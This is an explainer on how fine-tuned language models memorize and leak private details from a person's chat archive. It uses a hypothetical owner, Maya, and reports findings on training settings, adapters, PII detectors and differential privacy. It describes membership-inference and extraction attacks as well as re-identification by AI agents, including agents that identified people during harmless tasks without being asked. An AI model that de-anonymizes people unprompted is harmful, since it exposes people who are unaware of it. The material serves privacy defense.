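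Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the score to about 6,500 student essays containing personal details, to the invented applicants' files described earlier, and to clinical cases, each tagged with an invented patient identifier. In the clinical set, a model given just the identifier could name the diagnosis only if it had memorized which patient had what. Each model trained on 20 to about 3,300 examples, which is closer to the size of a personal archive than the 75,000 in the repetition experiment. Most of the models were small, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and most runs updated all the weights instead of an adapter. To compare runs, they used several scores as membership tests and rescaled each AUC so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation of trained-on secrets from unseen ones. Below, "leakage score" means this rescaled AUC.

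### Training time, learning rate and amount of data

People usually decide when to stop training by checking the *validation loss*, the loss on text kept out of training. It falls while the model learns things that apply to new text and rises once the model mainly fits the training examples. *Early stopping* keeps the version with the lowest validation loss. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared that version with one trained for longer, in 35 matched pairs of runs on the applicants' files. The early-stopped models gave a secret from their training data 2.6 times the probability of an unseen one, and the ratio grew to 112 with continued training. Across all three datasets, leakage rose until the models had made roughly ten times as many passes through the data as early stopping would have allowed, then levelled off.

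Models can still leak private details after early stopping. One small model trained on the essays had an AUC of 0.94 on the secrets at its stopping point. The model with a billion weights reached its stopping point on the essays after one or two passes, whereas the personal recipes in the first section make two to five. In two of its runs, the validation losses after the first and second pass differed by less than 0.02, but leakage differed about twofold. When the validation loss is that flat, it makes sense to use the earlier version.

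A higher learning rate increased leakage in 14 of 15 series of runs, even though each run stopped at its own best point. The higher rate still leaked more secrets when Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs that had reached the same training loss, most clearly on the clinical cases. This suggests that the increase doesn't come only from training the model further. They couldn't explain the increase, but they guess that a large step makes the model memorize more of one example before training on other examples erases it.

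Training programs usually average the gradients of several examples, a *batch*, before each update to the weights. When Ustaomeroglu and colleagues instead updated the weights after every clinical case, one pass through the data produced as much leakage as seventy passes in batches of sixteen at the same learning rate. This matters for people who train at home, because a gaming computer may have memory for only one or two conversations at a time. Most training software can add up gradients over several small batches before it updates the weights, and Maya should use this option.

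Leakage was also higher with fewer examples on every dataset. In the longer-trained runs on the applicants' files, the probability ratio between trained-on and unseen secrets was about 5,500 with 20 applicants and 2.7 with 2,198. In the clinical cases, this may be because small datasets got more passes before the validation loss turned upward. Elsewhere, small datasets leaked more without extra passes, presumably because each example accounts for a larger share of every update. A model trained on 500 of Maya's replies would therefore probably store each of them more firmly than one trained on 12,000 conversations.

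The findings on model size are mixed. On the clinical cases, larger models memorized more. On the essays, the largest model memorized the most when all sizes were trained at the same learning rate, but the least when it was trained at a lower rate than the others. An owner who moves from a 1-billion to an 8-billion-weight model therefore can't assume that leakage will rise or that it will fall, and the learning rate deserves more attention than size.

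### Why the validation loss can look healthy

The most useful of these experiments for a personal archive is by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who trained a model on 2,000 examples. Of these, 1,980 asked the model to copy an applicant's details out of a file, which is easy to learn. The other 20 asked for the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that was not in the file, so the model could answer correctly only by memorizing it.

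When the model trained on only the 20 impossible examples, its validation loss stopped improving after one pass, and early stopping ended the run. Adding ordinary examples kept the validation loss falling for about ten passes, and each pass gave the model another chance to store the 20 numbers. When training stopped, the probability ratio on those numbers was 66 times as high as without the ordinary examples for a 70-million-weight model, and 15 times as high for a 160-million-weight model. Results varied enough between runs that only the order of magnitude is reliable.

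Validation loss can't reveal this. If Maya holds out some conversations to measure it, they don't contain the door code, so the loss doesn't change when the model stores the code. Meanwhile, the thousands of replies in which she sounds like herself keep lowering the loss, so she keeps training. The same happened with the essays, where leakage rose from the start of training, before validation loss had reached its lowest point. Someone's phone number is like a favourite number in the middle of ordinary prose.

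The secrets in the experiments were unique, but private details in a personal archive can repeat. Suppose ten of Maya's conversations contain her sister's phone number, and she holds out a random tenth of all her conversations for validation. The chance that at least one of those ten is held out is about 65 percent. If it is, a model that has memorized the number gets a *lower* validation loss. The effect on the average will be tiny, because a phone number is a few tokens among many thousands, but it makes memorization look like an improvement.

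### Penalizing what only one half of the data supports

Because TRA is a simple formula, a training program can compute it for every token while it trains and act on it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' method, TRAP, first trains an ordinary reference model on one half of the data and freezes it. It then trains the target model on the other half with this loss for each token:

−log p(token) + w · max(0, TRA − ε)

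The first term is the ordinary loss. The second penalizes the target model for giving a token noticeably more probability than the reference does, where ε is the tolerated lead and w is the strength of the penalty. With ε = 0.1, the phrase "no worries", which has a TRA of 0.07, trains as usual, but the 7 in the door code, at 1.61, is over the limit. If w is 1, the penalty exactly cancels the push to learn the digit, and if w is 2, it reverses the push and drives the digit's probability back toward the reference's. If all four digits end up within the limit, the target model gives the code at most e^0.4, or about 1.5, times the reference's probability, which is 1.5 chances in 10,000 instead of one in fifty. Nobody has to mark which tokens are secret, which matters to someone who can't remember what is in their 12,000 conversations.

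The table compares methods for a 160-million-weight model on the mixture with the 20 favourite numbers. The leakage score is the worst of four. With only 20 secrets, scores up to about 0.27 can arise by chance, and a model that never trained on the data scored 0.11.

| Method | Loss on new text | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.012 | close to 1 |
| Weight decay | 0.0115 | 0.98 |
| Dropout | 0.0103 | 0.96 |
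| Gradient clipping | 0.0139 | 0.80 |
| Goldfish loss, dropping one token in three | 0.0254 | 0.72 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.0070 | 0.51 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.0076 | 0.34 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.0098 | 0.17 |
| TRAP, w = 2 | 0.0149 | 0.08 |
| TRAP with LoRA, rank 64, w = 1 | 0.0084 | 0.14 |

Weight decay, which keeps weights small, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, are standard ways to reduce overfitting, but they had almost no effect on leakage. Both act on all tokens alike, so they can't distinguish a number nobody could predict from a pattern that is merely hard to learn.

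*Goldfish loss* leaves a pseudorandom selection of tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a complete passage. It helped a little on the mixture and somewhat more on the essays. It protects short secrets poorly. If it drops one token in four, the model learns about three digits of a four-digit code, and someone who has three digits needs at most ten attempts to find the last. Since the selection usually depends on the preceding words, it would drop different digits of the sister's number in different conversations, and the model could learn the whole number from ten conversations.

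On the mixture, a low-rank LoRA adapter did nearly as well as TRAP without a second model or any new code, and its loss on new text was lower than with no defense. It did much worse on the clinical data, with only 20 training cases and an 8-billion-weight model. The undefended loss there was 1.62. TRAP reduced the leakage score to 0.30 with a loss of 1.71, while LoRA reduced it to 0.20 but raised the loss to 2.91. Each setting was run only once, with 20 secrets, so small differences mean little. Maya's archive is probably more like the mixture, because thousands of replies share her style and only a few contain anything secret.

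TRAP has two drawbacks for her. The released model learns from only half of the archive, because the other half goes to the reference. This is partly a benefit, because the door code appears in one conversation and so has an even chance of falling into the reference's half and never reaching the released model, provided she deletes the reference. The more serious drawback is that repeated secrets end up in both halves, like the contact's divorce in the first section. A random split puts her sister's number in both halves with a probability of 99.8 percent, and the penalty then doesn't apply to it. Ruben's diagnosis, which appears in three conversations, lands in both halves three times out of four. Splitting by contact doesn't solve this, because different people asked for the number. She could put the ten conversations that contain it into the same half by hand, but if she can find them,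 she can delete the number instead.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried the base model as the reference, which would need none of her own data, but it performed worst of all the references they tested. The penalty then applied to everything the model learned from fine-tuning, and leakage hardly changed. They conclude that the reference has to train on the same task without seeing the target model's examples. A model trained on the chats of another person who consented might qualify, but they didn't try one.

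### What a LoRA adapter limits

*Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* (2022) found that updating only a model's last layer led to far more memorization than updating all of its weights, for the same quality. Training fewer weights therefore didn't guarantee less memorization. The comparison also included small adapter modules, but not LoRA.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reported that models fine-tuned with LoRA reproduced almost none of their training text. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model generate 1,000 texts from an empty prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on the results. When the training data contained twenty copies of each paper, the detector flagged paraphrased training text in more than half of the output after full fine-tuning, but in close to none with a rank-16 LoRA adapter.

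The repetition experiment also used rank-16 adapters, and LLaMA revealed 95 percent of the secrets at twenty copies. The experiments used different data, but the difference in attack probably matters more. A model given an empty prompt could write about thousands of things, so it is unlikely to produce a particular phone number. Noor and colleagues supplied the words that came just before the secret. Wang and Li's result suggests that Maya's bot is unlikely to give her sister's number to a stranger who says hello, but it is weak evidence that the bot would withhold the number from a contact who asks for it.

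Attacks that use the model's probabilities reveal even more leakage. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) built a membership test around the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts wrongly. Training on a passage raises the probability of the correct token at these positions, even if the model still favors another token, but it changes little where the model is already right. At the wrongly predicted tokens, the test divides the total increase in probability relative to the base model by the total decrease. It needs no training, only one run of the passage through each model.

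Ilić and colleagues trained on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens in total, slightly more than Guo and colleagues' volunteer had. The table gives the share of training passages that the test identified on a set of news articles, at a rate of one false alarm per 100 passages from outside the training set.

| Model | All weights updated | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
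| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA helped at every model size, but its advantage shrank from 55-fold for the smallest model to about sixfold for the largest, which is the size Maya would use. On a different set of news items, the test identified 47 percent of the LoRA-trained Llama-2's training passages. These figures come from only one adapter setting. The test also needs the base model and the probabilities, so it applies to someone who holds the adapter file, not someone chatting on Telegram. Even one training pass with all weights updated was enough for the test to identify 54 percent of GPT-2-XL's training passages.

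Other studies also found that leakage grows with the adapter's rank. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorization increased with rank, but more slowly at higher ranks. The same holds for diffusion language models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the attack's AUC was 0.85 when all weights were updated, 0.64 with a rank-1,024 adapter and 0.53 with a rank-256 one. *JUMP* (2026), a stronger attack that can compare the model with its base model, reached 0.94 with full fine-tuning and between 0.51 and 0.68 with adapters.

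In *How LoRA Remembers?*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how much an adapter can hold when it is trained to memorize. They trained adapters on an artificial phone book and counted the names for which the model returned exactly the right number.

| Adapter rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 18.7% | 28.0% | 37.8% | 47.0% | 59.3% |
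| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 17.4% | 37.5% | 55.5% | 84.8% | 99.5% | 100% |

The rank-64 Llama adapter stored the entire phone book when trained with a method that concentrates on the tokens the model still gets wrong, so ordinary training hadn't filled its capacity. A rank-8 adapter that can hold a quarter or half of a phone book has plenty of room for a sister's number. A low rank limits how many separate details fit, and training on a real archive uses most of that capacity for the owner's style. But a low rank doesn't exclude any particular detail, and the adapter is more likely to store one that recurs in ten conversations than one that appears once.

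Xu and colleagues also explain why extraction counts can be misleading. A model that always picks the most probable token is certain to return the correct one if its probability is above 50 percent. Below that, the model may get one digit wrong, which can make the rest of the number wrong too, because each later digit is predicted from the ones before it. Some of their models had an average loss near zero and still reproduced almost nothing correctly. An extraction count can therefore miss a ten-digit number even when the model has learned nine of its digits.

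Where the adapter sits also affects how much the model memorizes. In each attention layer, the *query* and *key* tables determine which earlier words the model draws on, and the *value* and *output* tables determine what it takes from them. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* reports that adapters on value and output tables memorize more than adapters of equal size on query and key tables. But they also tend to improve performance more, so without them Maya's model would probably lose some of the likeness.

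### Settings for Maya's model

None of these experiments measured leakage from a model trained on one person's archive. The Enron emails, one of the datasets used in *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods* and by Ilić and colleagues, come from many employees of one company. Shi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues trained models on individual people's archives, but they tested how convincing the imitations were. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of each recommendation below than for any precise value.

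| Setting | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the loss counts | Maya's replies only | Contacts' messages never become targets |
| Adapter | LoRA, rank 4 | Guo and colleagues got a good likeness at this rank; leakage rises with rank |
| Learning rate | Start at 0.00001 and raise it only if the replies don't sound like her | Higher rates leaked more even at equal training loss |
| Batch | 16 replies per update, adding up gradients if memory is short | Single-example updates leaked far more |
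| Passes | One, and another only if the validation loss falls clearly | Leakage rises with every pass |
| Clipping | Limit each reply's gradient separately | Large reductions at ten copies in two of four models |

The starting values may well be too conservative. At that learning rate, one pass over 12,000 conversations might teach the model little of her style, in which case she would have to raise the rate or add a pass. She should change one setting at a time and stop at the first version her friends find acceptable, because the repetition experiment showed how much extra leakage can come with the last few points of performance. Ordinary training software often clips only whole batches, which protects less than clipping each example. Software written for differentially private training can do the latter, and she can use it with the noise turned off.

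Another option is to train on less of the archive. If she trains on 500 conversations chosen at random, the model will probably store each of them more firmly. But the sample has only about a 4 percent chance of including the conversation with the door code, a 12 percent chance of including any mention of Ruben's diagnosis, and a 35 percent chance of including the sister's number. Shi and colleagues found that 500 examples were enough to match the best model that relied on prompting, so this might be a worthwhile tradeoff. She could also read a selection this small in full before training on it.

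TRAP is worth using only for an owner who can write training code. In these experiments, a low-rank adapter achieved most of the same reduction on the mixture, and TRAP would not catch the sister's number.

With these settings, the door code should be the safest of the three secrets. It never appears in a target, and even when every secret was a target, the cautious runs in the repetition experiment leaked at most 0.8 percent of those with a single copy. This protection depends on the setting in the table's first row. If Maya uses a tool that trains on everybody's messages, the code becomes a target, and one of the better-tuned models leaked 30 percent of such secrets.

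The risk of leaking Ruben's diagnosis is harder to judge. The diagnosis appears in one target and in different words elsewhere, so verbatim extraction is unlikely. But the experiments measured strings such as phone numbers, where the model has to get every digit right. The model could reveal that Ruben has cancer just by making one common word more probable than "fine" when somebody asks how he is. The training settings should weaken that association, but no result here shows by how much.

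The sister's number will probably leak to anyone who asks for it. At ten copies, extraction rates ranged from 0 to 88 percent with the cautious settings, depending on the model, and from 69 to 96 percent with the better-tuned settings. With clipping, the worst-case rate was 41 percent. Maya can't tell in advance where her own model will fall in that range, so she should take the number out of the archive before she trains.

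## Cleaning the archive before training

Maya can search for her sister's number and delete it, but she can't search for details she has forgotten, and her 12,000 conversations contain many of them. Cleaning an archive therefore combines steps that depend on her memory with automatic ones that cover the rest. It makes sense to start with the crudest steps, since they leave fewer conversations for the slower steps to check.

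### Leaving out people and topics

If Maya drops a chat from the archive, nothing in it can leak, including private details that a filter would miss. She might drop her chats with her doctor and with everyone who refused consent. Her archive has 12,000 conversations with 40 contacts, so dropping an average contact removes about 300 conversations, or 2.5 percent of the data, and should hardly affect the model's general likeness to her. But the model won't learn how she writes to that person. Without her chats with her sister, for example, it will probably answer her sister the way it answers everyone else.

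This step misses what people say about a contact in other chats, such as Maya's message to her sister about Ruben's diagnosis. To protect Ruben, Maya also has to search those chats for his name and nicknames.

To filter out topics, users can add words or phrases to WeClone's *blocked_words* list. By default, the software removes every sentence that contains one. Maya could block "cancer", "lymphoma" and "chemo", though she would also lose a few remarks about star signs. The list would miss Ruben's joke about being bald by spring, which contains no medical word. The list is also stored in the same settings file as the training options, so if Maya shared that file when asking for help with her setup online, readers could see which subjects she wanted to hide.

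### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes memorization more likely, so removing long duplicates should help. In a personal archive such as Maya's, most exact duplicates are either forwarded messages and automatic notices, which she can delete without loss, or short phrases such as "no worries", which are part of how she writes. If she kept only one copy of each short phrase, the model would learn the wrong frequencies. A sensible rule is to remove only duplicates above a certain length, say ten words.

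Exact matching doesn't help Maya's sister, whose number appears in ten differently worded replies. Looser matching doesn't fully solve the problem either. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that removing repeated sequences aggressively can make a model worse, and that models memorize across passages that aren't very similar. Maya would have to count how often a fact appears instead of how often a text does. If she kept only one of the ten replies, the number would be about as exposed as the secrets that appeared once in the previous section's experiments.

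It is unclear how much she gains by removing only a few copies of a detail. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, found no consistent link between repetition and leakage when details appeared fewer than ten times. They tested whether an attacker could connect a detail to the right person, which is harder than getting the model to complete a familiar sentence. Cutting ten copies of a number to five may therefore do little against a contact who asks the model for a named person's number, and deleting all ten is safer.

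The training software can also create duplicates. Some recipes build one example per reply, each containing the whole conversation so far. If the loss includes all of Maya's replies in every example, the model trains on her first reply in a twenty-reply conversation twenty times. She should either compute the loss only on the last reply in each example or use each full conversation once.

### Finding and replacing identifiers

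By default, WeClone filters messages with Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines text patterns, hand-written rules and a small model that recognizes names and places. The filter removes phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers, IP addresses, place names, international bank account numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses, ages and generic ID numbers. It isn't set to remove personal names, passwords or health information. WeClone's documentation warns that the filter isn't guaranteed to find everything, and offers the blocked words for that reason.

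A detector's *recall* is the share of private details that it finds, so its miss rate is one minus the recall. Its *precision* is the share of the details it flags that are private. Furukawa and Oprea measured both for Presidio on invented English conversations in which people ask a chatbot about medical problems.

| Type of detail | Found (recall) | Correctly flagged (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
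| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Date or time | 100% | 13% |
| Place | 62% | 56% |

Presidio does well on phone numbers because they have a recognizable format. It missed more than a third of places, including some street addresses. Seven out of eight items it flagged as dates weren't dates, and some were doses of medication. WeClone doesn't remove dates, so messages like "see you at eight" stay intact, but people's birthdays also stay in the training data.

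Detectors do much worse on details without a fixed format. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. The table shows their recall for the most sensitive details, including health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | Type | Sensitive details found |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and name recognition | 7% |
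| GLiNER | Small model that marks passages | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small model that marks passages | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 77% |

The gap was similar for partial mentions, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2 percent of them, GPT-4.1 found 78 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 percent. Vats and colleagues caution that the language models may have done so well on sensitive details because generated text states them clearly. Friends who write about an illness are often vague, so Maya should expect a miss rate above 23 percent.

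Language models also remove less harmless text by mistake. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that, on transcripts of maths tutoring, Presidio found 75 to 78 percent of identifiers, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was private because it mistook mathematical notation for personal data. Several leading language models had similar recall and far better precision, so Maya would lose fewer of her own words.

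The best detectors in the table run on a company's servers, so using them would mean uploading the archive, which Maya avoided by training at home. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has open weights and could run on her computer. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a recall of 63 percent for it on a small test set, and the largest group of misses was addresses outside the English-speaking world. A general open-weight model may do better. Szep and colleagues searched hospital records with fixed rules and a compressed version of Llama 4 Scout on their own servers, and found nearly all the names, along with many false positives. When they checked by hand, almost every detail the process had missed was a slightly different form of one it had found elsewhere. So once a detector has found her sister's number, Maya can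 search the whole archive for those digits in every spacing, with and without the country code.

She also has to decide what to replace a detail with. Furukawa and Oprea trained models on conversations in which Presidio had replaced details with labels such as PERSON. The general quality scores fell only slightly, but the models began to write the labels in their replies. In tasks that required using a personal detail, only 64 percent of medical replies and 85 percent of legal replies were free of labels, compared with 100 percent without scrubbing. A friend who asks Maya's bot for her sister's number might receive the words PHONE_NUMBER, which leaks nothing but makes it clear that Maya isn't writing.

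Invented replacements avoid this, but the model may give out an invented number that belongs to a stranger. For the ten replies, Maya would do better to write a sentence she might really send, such as "I'll ask her to text you", so that the model learns to decline in her style.

Partial replacement can make leakage worse. Suppose Ruben sends the door code and Maya repeats it in her reply. If the filter removes the code from his message but not from hers, the model can no longer copy it from the context and has to memorize it, as in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment. Maya therefore needs to remove from her own replies whatever she removes from a contact's message.

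### Recognizing people from what remains

A text without names can still identify someone. Krčo and colleagues tested 12 anonymization tools on invented texts about people whose characteristics came from US census data. A language model then tried to identify the person each text described. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as an address, or enough other facts to narrow the US population to fewer than five people. Averaged across the tools, the re-identification risk was 44 percent when the original text gave the identifiers in standard form and 69 percent when it gave them in unusual forms. When the text only implied a fact, most tools failed to reduce the risk.

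AI agents with web search do better still. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 invented interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit. They removed the names and asked 15 configurations of AI models to identify the interviewees. The best five identified 47 to 48 percent. Wen and Li then masked all other named entities, such as organizations and places, in a sample of transcripts that models could identify, and at least one model still identified 85.3 percent of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, although several models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked.

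These figures probably overstate the risk from strangers. Wen and Li's interviewees had websites and had publicly discussed their work, while Ruben may have left few traces online. The attackers also had the complete text, whereas someone chatting with Maya's bot sees only what the model has stored and repeats. The figures are a better guide to the risk if she published the cleaned archive.

Suppose Maya changes "Ruben" to "Daniel" throughout her archive, and the bot tells a member of the quiz team that Daniel dropped out when he got ill. That friend can recognize Ruben without a web search. The new name protects Ruben from the public but does almost nothing against the forty contacts who know him. Using the same new name everywhere also keeps all the facts about Ruben together, so anyone who recognizes him once learns the rest. Using a different name in each conversation would break that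 link but leave the model confused about who Maya's friends are.

### Rewriting, and training on generated text

A language model can also rewrite messages to remove the identifying facts. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) instructs the model to change as little as possible, make details more general and invent nothing, so it may not, for example, turn a dog into a cat. Under these rules, "the hospital has moved my biopsy forward" might become "an appointment has moved".

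In some methods, one model rewrites the text, another tries to guess private facts from the result, and the first uses the guesses to rewrite it again. Krčo and colleagues found that this reduced the risk drastically when the method had an exact list of the characteristics to protect, but worked less well with a generic or inaccurate list. Maya can supply a good list for Ruben, but she can't list facts that she has forgotten or never noticed.

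The model learns to imitate the replies of the archive's owner, so if another model rewrites them, hers will pick up that model's voice. Her contacts' messages serve only as input, and changing them has little effect on how much the model sounds like her, as long as her replies still make sense. She could therefore rewrite her contacts' messages freely and delete or edit by hand any of her own replies that contain something private.

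She could go further and have a model generate a new archive in her style. *Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on generated text avoids leaks. The researchers gave a 12-billion-weight model the openings of about 2,200 emails from the Enron collection, a public set of emails from a failed company, and had it write the rest. They fine-tuned three smaller models on the resulting text, showed them five examples of names with email addresses, and asked them for people's email addresses. Successful extractions rose from 36 to 52 for the smallest model, from 41 to 53 for the next and from 48 to 58 for the largest.

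These addresses came from the Enron emails, which all the models had already seen in their original training, not from a private archive that the generated text was meant to protect. Fine-tuning on text full of names and addresses seems to have made the models more likely to reveal some of what they had learned earlier. The roughly 2,000 generated emails contained more than 60,000 name-and-address pairs. Akkus and colleagues also counted an address as extracted if it was at least 80 percent similar to the real one, so a model could succeed just by having learned how companies form addresses from names. Extraction held steady or rose for most prompts even when they replaced the names and addresses with invented ones.

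Their second experiment tested membership inference. They fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion weights on generated legal questions and answers, then measured how well an attacker could tell which court opinions had been in its original training data. The best attack scored an AUC of 0.53 before fine-tuning and 0.87 after the worst of many training configurations. As in the first experiment, the documents at risk came from the base model's training data.

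Furukawa and Oprea's later work separates these two sources of leakage. They put invented personal details into chatbot conversations, because a model may already know the details in public collections. An attacker who knew only a person's name and had fifty guesses found the right email address for 7.9 percent of people before fine-tuning and 15.9 percent afterwards. On average, each person appeared in fewer than three conversations. A rewritten archive would therefore still leak whatever private details the rewriting model left in the replies. Neither team fine-tuned on rewritten private messages, so nobody has measured how much rewriting would help Maya.

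### Private details that appear only in the inputs

The last step is to compute the loss only on Maya's replies. This doesn't make the model sound less like her, because it isn't meant to write like Ruben. How much this step helps depends on how much a model stores from text it reads but isn't trained to produce, which Szep and colleagues studied.

They fine-tuned models on three datasets whose tasks didn't require personal names. The first had about 30,000 invented financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorted by type. The second had 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it extracted facts about tumours. The third had the 26,306 discharge summaries described earlier, from which it wrote follow-up plans. Most runs used a Llama model with about a billion weights and a rank-8 adapter, and continued until the validation loss stopped improving.

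In the main test, the model received the fifty tokens before a name and had to complete it. Fine-tuning raised the number of correctly completed names in the financial documents from 3,402 to 3,601, but the number of distinct names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. Szep and colleagues attribute the base model's high count to what it retained from its original training, which helps when documents contain familiar names. Neither the base model nor the fine-tuned model completed any names in the pathology reports. In the discharge summaries, the base model completed one name and the fine-tuned models completed fewer than one on average. The rise reported in the first section appeared only when the test also supplied the name's first letter.

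How often a name occurred in the discharge summaries explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it. Names in the document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorized them only at a learning rate ten times higher. Larger models generally completed more names even before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning didn't consistently increase the number for models with 8 to 12 billion weights. When given the first letter, an 8-billion-weight Llama model completed 83 names before fine-tuning and 48 after.

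Szep and colleagues then compared differential privacy with three other countermeasures. *Unlearning*, here with UnDial, trains the finished model to give chosen names less probability. *Regularization* does the same during fine-tuning. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the finished model on pairs of passages, one with the names masked and one with the names in place, to prefer the masked one. The table shows the results for the discharge summaries, with the first letter supplied. The values are averages over several runs, except for the base model and regularization. The task score compares the follow-up plans with the real ones, and 1 would be perfect.

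| Method | Task score | Names completed | Distinct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 25 | 15 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 46 | 14 |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 27 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 0.70 | 29 | 14 |
| Regularization (one run) | 0.68 | 6,841 | 142 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 31 | 13 |

Regularization failed badly, which Szep and colleagues attribute to conflicting training objectives. The other three methods cut the number of completed names by roughly 30 to 40 percent, close to the 25 that the base model completed without fine-tuning. When Szep and colleagues supplied no first letter and counted every name in the output that occurred anywhere in the records, differential privacy also reduced the count from an average of 1,562 to 327. On the financial documents, differential privacy barely reduced leakage and lowered accuracy from 87 to 75 percent, while DPO reduced the number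 of completed names to 2,616 at an accuracy of 79 percent. DPO was also the only method that clearly worked on the 8-billion-weight model, where it left 3 completed names. Combining differential privacy with DPO was no better than using only one of them.

Unlearning, regularization and DPO all need a list of names. If Maya has one, she can delete those names from the archive instead. But Szep and colleagues tested different names from the ones they used for unlearning, so unlearning may also protect some details that a detector missed.

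Szep and colleagues don't state whether the loss covered the input text, and their training software supports both options, which makes the study harder to apply to Maya. If the loss covered the inputs, the models were learning to predict the names directly, and a model like Maya's should store less than theirs did. If it didn't, their numbers are a fair estimate for details she only received. In either case, leakage from the inputs was small outside the financial documents, even though the attacker had the exact preceding words, so Maya has reason to spend most of her cleaning time on her own replies.

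She should also check that the separation works. If she types the wrong user ID into WeClone, a contact's messages could become targets. WeClone's documentation advises against using group chats. Forwarded messages can also cause problems: if Maya forwards Ruben's news to her sister, his words count as hers. Before training, she can print a few examples with the counted tokens marked and see whose words they are.

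### Maya's three secrets

The table shows what each step does to the three secrets if Maya applies it alone.

| Step | Sister's number, in ten of Maya's replies | Door code, in one message from Ruben | Ruben's diagnosis, in three conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the chat with Ruben | Stays | Gone | Maya's message to her sister stays |
| Remove exact duplicates | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| WeClone's Presidio filter | Very probably gone | Probably stays | Stays |
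| Blocked words | Gone, if she lists every spacing | Gone, if she blocks "code" | Plain mentions gone, joke stays |
| Language-model detector | Very probably gone | Probably gone | Plain mentions probably gone, joke probably stays |
| Count only Maya's replies | Still a target | Never a target | Only Maya's message is a target |

The phone number is the easiest to remove, although it was the most likely to leak. The door code is harder to find with a pattern, because four digits could also be a year or a price. A language model can use the surrounding words to identify it, and even if every filter misses the code, it is still never used as a training target.

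Ruben's cancer diagnosis could get through WeClone's filter, which has no category for it. If the results on invented records carry over, a language model would catch it perhaps three times in four when Maya's message says plainly that he has cancer. But she may have written "he starts treatment on Monday" or "poor thing, his hair", and a detector that judges one message at a time is unlikely to flag either. Maya can delete these messages because she remembers them, but she won't know to look for confidences she has forgotten.

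She can estimate how many conversations still contain private content by reading a random sample of the cleaned archive. If she reads 200 and finds nothing private, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1.5 percent of the conversations contain anything private. In an archive of 12,000, that could still be as many as about 180 conversations.

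## Differential privacy when the data come from one person

Cleaning could miss as many as 180 private conversations in Maya's archive. *Differential privacy* doesn't depend on finding them, because it limits how much any one piece of the training data can change the finished model, whatever that piece contains. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for computing statistics from many people's records. In a personal archive, every record comes through one person, which makes it harder to decide what should count as one piece and harder to protect it.

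### The definition

Suppose Maya has two copies of her archive. Copy D contains the conversation in which Ruben sent the door code, and copy D′ is identical except that this conversation is missing. She trains a model on each. Private training is random, so each copy could produce many different models. The training procedure M is (ε, δ)-*differentially private* if, for every such pair of archives and every set S of possible models,

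Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged.

S could be the set of all models that answer "4471" when asked for the code. If training without the conversation produces such a model once in 10,000 runs, then with ε = 5, training with the conversation can produce one with a probability of at most about 1.48% plus the small allowance δ, because e^5 is about 148. If ε and δ were both 0, the conversation would have no effect.

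The allowance, δ, needs to be very small. With δ = 0.00001, the definition would permit a procedure that published each conversation in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Over 12,000 conversations, that is an 11 percent chance of publishing at least one. The usual training method doesn't publish conversations this way, but this is why people choose a δ well below one divided by the number of examples.

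The inequality holds for every set S, so it covers any test someone could run on the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It applies even to tests by someone who has the adapter file and can query it without limit.

### DP-SGD

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It adds noise to the gradient clipping described earlier. Each update of the weights has four steps:

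1. Draw a batch of B examples at random.
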